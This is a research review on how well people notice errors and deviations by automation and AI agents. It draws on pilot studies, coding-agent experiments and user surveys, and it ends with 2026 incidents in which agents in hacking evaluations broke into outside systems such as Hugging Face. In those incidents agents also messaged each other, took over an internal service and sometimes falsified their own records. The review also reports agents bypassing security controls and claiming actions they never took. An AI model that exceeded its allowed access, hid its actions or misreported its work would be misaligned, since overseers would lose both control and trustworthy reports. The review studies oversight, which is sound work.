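Wickens, Onnasch, Angelia Sebok and Dietrich Manzey replied that the study was "no proper test" of the effect. They objected to the kind of automation it used and to how it measured operators' awareness of the situation. They also said that it did not measure routine performance and may have had too few participants, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported the effect.

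The lack of a measure of routine performance seems the most serious of these objections. If a study has not shown that extra automation helped in normal operation, the automation may not have changed the work enough to produce the drawback expected in a trade-off either. Small samples are common in research on professionals, who are expensive to recruit. If researchers compared two groups of 10 crews, for example, and the true difference were half a standard deviation, they would get a statistically significant result less than one time in five.

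However, the reply shows only that the nuclear study is weak evidence against the trade-off. The trade-off may still not occur in control rooms, where operators have colleagues, alarms and written procedures that students in a laboratory do not. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that someone has to demonstrate the effect there before designers can assume it. The study did not test whether professionals notice less when automation is more constant or more reliable, so the dispute does not settle that question.

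### Does experience protect against complacency?

Experience alone does not seem to protect people much from missing deviations. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. The pilots who overlooked the wrong descent mode were all experienced on the 747-400. In another study, pilots' performance on test scenarios was unrelated to their experience with flying or automation, but was related to how they thought the automation worked.

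On the flights that Berman observed, pilots in their first year in their aircraft and rank deviated about as often as the other pilots. Experience may still matter, because the airlines hired only pilots who already had a good deal of it. The finding might not hold at smaller airlines that hire pilots with a few hundred flying hours.

Experience may not help, partly because monitoring provides so little feedback. A pilot who skips a check usually sees no consequence, because the setting was correct anyway, whereas a pilot who handles the controls badly feels the aircraft respond at once. Dismukes and Berman think pilots' checking habits can slowly erode in this way without the pilots noticing. Mumaw's slides describe a similar problem with learning the automation on the job, where pilots get too little information about its state and its complexity can make its behaviour seem inconsistent.

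Some more specific kinds of experience may help. Crews on their first day together made an average of 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews, perhaps because colleagues learn to coordinate and become more comfortable correcting each other. Berman recorded more deviations in checklists and operating procedures, though not in monitoring, on the aircraft and procedures he knew best. He may have noticed more because he knew exactly what the crews were supposed to do, although those crews may also have deviated more often.

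## Do people notice when an AI agent departs from what they asked?

In controlled studies, people checking an AI agent's work miss about half or more of its errors when no failed test or error message reveals them. This happens even when checking is their only task, and they are often confident that the work is right.

### How checking an agent differs from watching a gauge

People checking an agent's work compare it with their request, and most requests leave a lot open. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants asked a web-browsing agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The aquarium charges different prices on different days and has separate prices for residents of Washington State. Three participants noticed the daily differences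 but disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. Whether an answer departs from such a request depends partly on choices the user has not yet made.

People can also read a gauge at a glance, while an agent leaves them a finished product, a long trace, or both. Mittal and colleagues point out that users must either rely on the agent's report, which may be inaccurate, or inspect the trace themselves. Checking at the wrong level of detail does not help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, notes that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out.

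People often start with the result. Many of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants looked mainly at the final answer, or examined the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight people, found that participants usually handled an agent's errors by reviewing its history from beginning to end. This works once someone suspects an error, but people have no reason to start reviewing if the answer seems plausible.

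People can miss what an agent does even when they watch it live. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. They often stopped an agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions. But eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

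### Silent defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults in a coding agent's work in an experiment with 36 participants. The participants were aged 19 to 35, and all knew at least basic Python, a programming language. Each completed six short tasks of the kind a gym's software might need, such as adding up members' charges.

The participant asked the agent to write a function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. The participant could then read or edit the code, run it on examples, reread the requirements and question the agent. The function had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

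Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, its code had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks. For the third, its code visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants saw their results after the first round.

They readily identified the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Success varied greatly between tasks, while average confidence hardly varied:

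| What the function had to do | What the agent's code did wrong | Defects resolved | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
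| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first listed reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of any class after their first | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |

Most people know that a refund should reduce a bill, so they have a clear expectation to check the code against. The error with back-to-back classes came from writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", and it affects the result only when one class ends exactly as another begins. The 39% therefore depends on which defects were chosen as well as on the participants, and six harder defects could have produced a much lower figure.

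Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants wrongly suspected correct code, so their results cannot separate sensitivity from willingness to report a fault. In a related task in *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of errors of two points on the rating scale to 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. The system rated videos and took no actions, so this is only indirect evidence about agents, but it suggests that people can miss more than half of an AI system's errors while still objecting to some of its correct work.

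### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each of them got with each silent defect. In 43 tasks the defect remained at the end:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
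| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant checked the code in at least one way beyond the compulsory checks. Most of the unsuccessful checks were too general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. The supplied example did not necessarily use the faulty part of the program, so running it again might not reveal the fault.

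Asking the agent to check its own work has a similar weakness. One participant copied the instructions into a message and asked the agent to handle the edge cases, which are unusual inputs that often expose faults. The participant was relying on the agent to work out what might go wrong, though it had already made a mistake. Another participant noticed that the supplied example did not test capital letters, tried some, and saw the code fail. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers at work also sometimes treat test results as guarantees that code is correct.

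The four people who saw the defect but failed to fix it count as failures in the 39%, although they did detect it by the definition used for gauges. Participants recognised at least 30 of the 71 defects, or about 42%.

The participants did worse than the older findings might suggest. People who had only gauges to watch caught nearly every failure, but these participants missed more than half the defects, even though they had only the agent's work to check and could continue until they were satisfied. Their difficulty was closer to that of the Boeing 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode label without noticing the error.

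Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In the second round their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better, though they were no more likely to do extra checks. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and seeing their results between rounds probably helped too. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks, began to suspect a trap after learning that one had failed. Users at work seldom get a list of the faults they have just missed, so their performance may be closer to the first-round figure.

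### Programming skill and recent failures

Participants who rated themselves as better programmers resolved more defects. The six beginners resolved 17% of them and the 23 intermediate programmers 39%. Even the seven advanced programmers resolved only 57%. The beginner and advanced groups are small and the trend is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), but it makes sense, because someone who can read the code has more ways to find a fault in it.

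People who often gave AI agents long tasks were not detectably more thorough or successful than people who rarely did. This agrees with the findings on pilots, whose performance depended more on how they thought the automation worked than on how long they had used it.

A visible failure may make people check the next task more carefully, but the evidence is weak. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful and that a single success undid the effect. This would fit the finding that people monitor automation better when its reliability keeps changing.

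However, the 11 tasks came from only six people, because each participant did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds. If a few of them were poor at finding defects, that could explain much of the difference. The permutation test that allows for repeated results from the same person gives p = 0.046, so one or two different outcomes could have made the difference non-significant.

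The 9% rate is also lower than we would expect if extra caution had merely worn off. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round resolved 14 of 36 (39%), and those who had a correct task between the visible failure and the silent defect should have returned to about that rate. The paper's counts also disagree slightly. Its overall percentages imply 14 resolved defects after a visible failure, but its separate counts of 12 and one total 13. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, and it needs a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

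### What people miss in a trace

Someone who asks an agent to look something up often has only the answer and the trace, whereas the volunteers in the coding study could run the agent's work to see whether it failed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this situation in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser while the user watches. Its trace shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might at work, and could change the plan or take over the browser.

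The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and ten of 12 attempts at the aquarium question. The most common reason for the aquarium errors, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which only two people noticed, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

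Participants sometimes missed errors even when they read the trace carefully. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

These figures are failure rates for the person and the agent together, so they do not show how many errors people overlooked. Some participants noticed a problem and accepted it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Another got five of the six relevant recipes, noticed that one was missing, and thought five was probably good enough. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted as they saw what the agent found, which makes it hard to say what counted as a deviation.

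Most participants found the trace long and repetitive. The second study therefore tested three shorter displays, with the full trace still available. Participants saw a task and the agent's finished answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

| Display | What it showed | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
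| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written account linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. It is unclear how much of its advantage came from the display itself, because each display had its own three tasks, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer. If the errors in the flowchart's tasks were harder to see, the flowchart would have done badly even if it was a good display. The researchers also prepared the displays by hand, so automatically generated ones might be less accurate.

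### When a reasonable process leads to a wrong answer

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others were satisfied because the display included evidence for each part of the answer, although some had not looked at all the screenshots.

Checking the agent's process can help people catch errors. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required. An unreasonable process is strong evidence of an error, but an agent can also choose sensible steps and carry one out badly, so a reasonable process is much weaker evidence that everything went right.

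An invented example shows how weak it can be. Suppose that 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable in 98% of runs with a right answer and 90% of runs with a wrong one. For a user who has seen a reasonable process, the chance that the answer is wrong is

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 28%

The user has learned almost nothing but may feel much more certain. To find the error, they would have to check what happened within the steps, such as whether a price came from the aquarium's website or from the agent's estimate.

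This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it emphasised the order of steps but left out much of what happened in them. But participants also struggled when they could not see the process. With the specification, some felt the requirements were separated from their context, and they went back to the original trace more often than with the other two displays.

### A clearer interface, and more confidence in wrong answers

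For the third study, the researchers combined the most useful features in one interface. It listed the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, along with the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant text and screenshot in the trace. The 12 new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace, and had about five minutes for each. Half the answers were wrong.

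When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard trace. With so few people, the true effect on speed could be zero or much larger than this difference. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the standard trace.

This small gain came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer right answers, two with the standard trace and none with the new interface. The published accuracy figures and confidence averages imply that participants caught the same 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with both interfaces.

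Participants who missed an error were more confident when they had used the new interface. Their confidence averaged 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.6 for those who had used the standard trace. There were only 11 misses with each interface, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

A plausible reason is that the marks beside the requirements were based on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. A user who took the ticks as independent confirmation was counting the same evidence twice. Participants also tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

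The study may underestimate how much a better display helps. Participants could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would help them equally with either interface. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

Larger pieces of work may be harder to check. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into an agent's research paper and had people review it. Some reviewers had only the paper and its code, while others could also question an AI agent with access to the full research record. The findings of reviewers who could question the agent matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of the other reviewers' findings. Since a rate cannot exceed 100%, the other reviewers' rate was at most about 11%.

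### Does helping with the plan improve judgement?

When an agent shows its plan before acting, users have a chance to catch problems early. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people are better at judging a plan when they can edit it. Its 248 online participants used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. About half could edit the plans, and the rest had to accept them. Separately, about half reviewed each action before the agent took it, and the rest let the agent run. Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed.

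Being able to edit the plans did not improve people's judgement of them. In every group, trust matched plan quality in about half of cases, because people trusted most plans whether they were good or not. Among participants who could not edit, about 13% distrusted the flawed plans on average and about 13% distrusted the good ones, so they showed almost no ability to tell the two apart.

That is slightly unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan could still work. The agent carried out the flawed plan for the credit card task correctly 78% of the time without help, so people who trusted it were often right about the outcome.

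A currency task gives a clearer test. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both in one step and the agent could take only one action per step, so every run with the unedited plan failed. Participants who could edit plans had a tutorial that covered the one-action limit, and they could split the step with one click. Even so, the task succeeded in only 10% to 13% of their runs.

Editing also made good plans worse. On a five-point quality scale, the three good plans started at 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after participants edited them. He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

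Reviewing each action helped in one task, where the agent had a good plan for a trip to Japan but often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. With unedited plans, the share of correct results rose from 6% when the agent ran by itself to only 23% when people reviewed its actions.

The agent used GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time, and current agents would probably avoid many of these mistakes. But better models also write more convincing plans, so the remaining flaws may be no easier to find.

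### Confidence as a guide to detection

The evidence suggests that asking reviewers how sure they are and rechecking the doubtful cases would catch few of the errors they miss. In the coding study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained (79%). A second reviewer who looked only at work rated 3 or below would have seen the other nine.

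Average confidence was almost as high for unresolved defects as for resolved ones (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second). Seeing their first-round results barely affected participants' confidence, even though some learned that they had handed over faulty code. The less experienced programmers missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar pattern with the standard trace, where average confidence on the seven-point scale was 3.5 when people caught a wrong answer and 3.6 when they missed one.

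One likely reason is that people base their confidence on the checks they have done. If three general checks miss a defect, the reviewer has three reassuring results and no sign that a fourth would have caught it.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants in the coding study resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, out of five, on the one they resolved. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not necessarily check more. Participants also gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

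The time people spent differed more clearly, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and breathing did not differ reliably. Eye movements were not a consistent signal either, because the differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. A very quick review may therefore be a better warning sign than a reviewer's uncertainty, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing defects that people had already found.

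## How do AI agents' deviations come to light in everyday use?

In everyday use, people rarely seem to catch an AI agent's deviation as it happens. They usually find it afterwards, when they check the work or something goes wrong, and sometimes an outsider finds it first. The evidence comes from users' reports, interviews, usage data and incident records. Deviations that nobody noticed don't appear in the reports, interviews or incident records, and in usage data they look like any other action the user allowed.

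### What users report

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts from each community until they had 15 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect, and sorted these 120 posts into categories. They had a language model search samples of the other posts for failures that did not fit these categories, which brought the total to 23, and then used a model to label the whole collection. They left out general complaints, service outages and cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task.

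The model found failures in 4,367 posts (2.7%), which described 6,623 separate instances. These are some of the categories:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction ("instruction violation") | 13.0% |
| Left the agreed or expected course ("execution deviation") | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
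| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |

Most of the other categories are deviations too, because the user had reason to expect something else.

The model that labelled the posts probably undercounted the failures in them. In a test on 95 posts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, 95% of the failures the model identified were real, averaged across categories, but it found only 66% of those the researchers had found.

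The percentages do not measure how often agents deviate, because nobody knows how many tasks these users gave their agents. They may not even indicate which deviations are most common. Suppose that agents ignore 500 instructions and bypass 500 security controls, and that users notice 80% of the ignored instructions but only 10% of the bypassed controls. If users post about everything they notice, ignored instructions will make up 89% of the reports, although the two failures are equally common.

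Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Instruction violations, execution deviations and two related categories together fell from 31% of reported failures to 21% over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models now follow instructions better, and that users have responded by giving them larger tasks, which leave more room for wasted time and money. That is plausible, but the share would also fall if users were reading less of their agents' work, or if the remaining departures had become harder to see.

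### How noticeable users think failures are

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026. Each participant read scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories. For each one, they said whether they had experienced such a failure and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

The more serious people thought a category was, the harder they expected it to be to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People judged several categories both serious and hard to notice: bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, giving work to other agents without authority, and reporting actions that never took place. Experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of videos caught larger errors more often, but the two findings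 are compatible because an agent that fails to ask permission can do great harm without appearing to make a large error.

Participants were also more likely to report experiencing the failures that they considered easy to notice. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, which is visible in the agent's replies, 13 had experienced it. Only five of 17 reported an agent bypassing a security control, and only one of 14 reported an agent exposing private information. These failures may be rarer, but a user who hadn't noticed an agent bypassing a control would also say that it had never happened.

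People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who merely thought it plausible. Everyone who reported a failure had noticed it at least once, while people who had overlooked the same failure counted as not having experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for, but this grouping would produce a difference in the same direction even if it did not.

People also forget many of the failures they do notice. The researchers first asked survey participants to describe a time an agent had not met their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind being studied, and nobody mentioned flattery or apology. Across the 23 categories, the share of people who recognised a failure from a scenario had no detectable relationship with how often people recalled it unprompted or how often it appeared on Reddit. These shares are imprecise because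 only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but a ranking of the most reported failures is a poor guide to which ones users encounter most often.

### How developers check agents at work

Interviews can show what people do to catch deviations, though not how many they catch. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all of whom used agents at work at least weekly. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

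The researchers describe four forms of oversight work. In "a priori control", developers set limits before they assign a task, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. In "co-planning", they work out with the agent how it will do the task, often by breaking it into small pieces. In "real-time monitoring", they watch the agent as it works, and in "post hoc review", they inspect the result.

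These developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning as it worked. They relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers assigned small, simple tasks that the agent finished quickly. If so, that reason for not watching doesn't apply to people who now leave agents running for hours.

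Developers did most of their checking after the agent had written the code. One developer read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because there was a lot of unfamiliar code. Each correction also required another full review, since the agent might have changed something else too. Developers took four shortcuts to save effort.

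Some developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, which is tempting because they had worked on the plan with the agent and it is much shorter than the code. One said they read the plan and the final result and did not care what happened in between. But rereading a plan cannot reveal whether the agent followed it, and the 763 execution deviations in the Reddit posts include cases where an agent departed from a plan its user had accepted. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' survey had learned this and now always reviewed the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

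Developers also relied on passing tests. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. That may be true, but someone would have to make sure the tests covered everything the software was supposed to do. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment all passed the automatic checks.

Another shortcut was to skim the output, the agent's explanations or a summary of changes for anything odd. Skimming can catch a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is unlikely to catch a "less than or equal to" that should have been "less than".

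Developers tended to trust the agent when the work was beyond their expertise. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes; otherwise it can mislead, as it did on the Royal Majesty.

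Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than people can examine. That is fair, and it fits the argument that checking less can be rational. But the developers could not know how many deviations their shortcuts let through. They were also experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, unlike many people who use agents.

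### How often users approve, reject and interrupt

Companies that run agents can record users' actions instead of asking about them. The most detailed published figures concern Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Until August 2026, users had to approve each command or file change by default, but they could switch to automatic approval.

Anthropic published a study of this in February 2026. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had used it 750 times, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, as Blockchain News reports. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before handing back to the user.)

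Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, but not necessarily because they have become better at noticing trouble. The increase may largely reflect the switch to automatic approval, since a user who approves each action individually can stop the agent by refusing one and has less need to interrupt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual, but people also interrupt because they have changed their minds or forgotten to mention something. And those who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who gave up after 20.

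The study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reprinted in The Greek Courier (2026), notes another possible reason for the switch besides trust: some users may have been adjusting the default settings to suit a preference for more independence.

More recently, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, a habit it calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

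The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who never reads them will approve 100%, and a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous one will approve 99.9%. Anthropic commissioned a more informative test, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most such requests with an automatic check. Even so, the decline suggests that repeated approval itself makes people less careful.

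Users treated plans differently, rejecting 39% of them. Some of these rejections must have been requests for a different approach rather than responses to a fault. Still, the contrast matches what the developers said in interviews. People examine the plan and then pay much less attention to the individual steps, where an agent departs from it.

Since 14 August, an automatic check has reviewed actions by default in new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions, so approval rates after that date will be a weaker measure of how closely people pay attention.

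### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Incident records can show how long a deviation went unnoticed if they give the dates when it happened and when it was discovered. An organisation may discover an incident well after it happens and disclose it later still, and an incident database can add another delay. For example, the OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but it covers events between April and July that Anthropic had discovered by 24 July and disclosed on 30 July.

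The best-documented cases come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In both, agents taking tests of their hacking ability broke into the systems of outside organisations. One of these was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The tests differed from ordinary use because they ran without some of the safeguards in the companies' public products, but the companies also had logs, monitoring tools and security staff that most users of agents lack.

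| When it happened | When the operator learned of it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| From April: Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | 23 to 24 July | Anthropic staff, in a review of old test runs |
| 12 to 26 May: OpenAI's agents start exchanging messages and later reach the internet without permission | Around 26 May, at least in part | An internal OpenAI team |
| 26 June to 4 July: OpenAI's agents take control of an internal software service | 27 June for suspicious activity, 5 July for the takeover | OpenAI's monitoring tools, then the staff who investigated |
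| 11 to 13 July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were, then OpenAI staff |
| 19 July: OpenAI's agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool |

In these cases, nobody is known to have caught the deviation by following an agent's work step by step. The alerts came from security tools that detected unusual network activity or a service that had stopped working. Such tools can detect some effects of a deviation without comparing the agent's behaviour with its task, but staff still have to work out what those effects mean.

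### How OpenAI traced the attack

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its security system used a language model to pick out suspicious events, according to SecurityBrief UK. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know who was responsible, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

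On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged the agents' activity inside OpenAI, but at first nobody had reason to connect it with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents nine days after it began, while investigating something else. The discovery might have taken longer if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, although Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

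Staff had noticed some of the earlier signs that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as missed warnings. After the alert on 27 June, they traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. People expect to see suspicious network activity in a hacking test, which probably made the deviation look more normal than it was.

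On 5 July, staff shut down the service after discovering that agents had taken it over. However, the incident-response leaders did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. To judge how bad the decisions were at the time, we would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

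### What Anthropic found when it looked

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic decided to check whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off, although no alarm had alerted it to a problem. It began reviewing records on 23 July, found signs of a problem that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

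The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been available for roughly three months or more. In four of the six runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that its target was real and continued anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time of its statement, and neither had detected the intrusion.

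Anthropic had told the models to break into a target and said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore considers the incident closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That is a reasonable view of who was to blame, but the models' behaviour was still a deviation because Anthropic expected them to stay inside the test.

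Once someone knew what to look for, it took about a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for months. But the review was a search for unauthorised internet access, so it is much weaker evidence about other kinds of deviation in the same runs.

### Gaps in the incident records

Even a thorough investigation may not recover everything that happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI without payment. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

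The investigators had around 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data. In about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated, agents had also falsified parts of the account of what they did, though only on a small scale.

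The known delays, which range from less than a day to more than 12 weeks, are also a biased sample because they come only from deviations that someone eventually found. Any deviation from April that is still undiscovered has already lasted longer than those in the table, but it won't be counted in the average until someone notices it.

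## What helps people notice deviations?

Most remedies researchers have tested get people to look more often or show them where to look. They help less when someone looks at the right evidence but fails to recognise the deviation, like the Boeing 747 pilots who looked at the label showing the wrong mode and did nothing.

### Training with real failures

People learn more from seeing automation fail than from hearing that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches in a study of 24 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and listed the repairs. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

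The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test, it handled nine faults correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to respond before conditions became extreme, compared with 18% of those who had also experienced missed alarms. Each group had about ten people, so these percentages represent roughly eight students and two students.

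The warned group caught up with the other group after this one failure. When the aid missed another fault, 22% of the warned group overlooked it, compared with 18% of the other group. Outside the laboratory, though, the first missed alarm may cause harm.

The training did not protect students against wrong diagnoses. For the last fault, the alarm went off as it should, but the diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of all students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system any more often when the aid gave no alarm.

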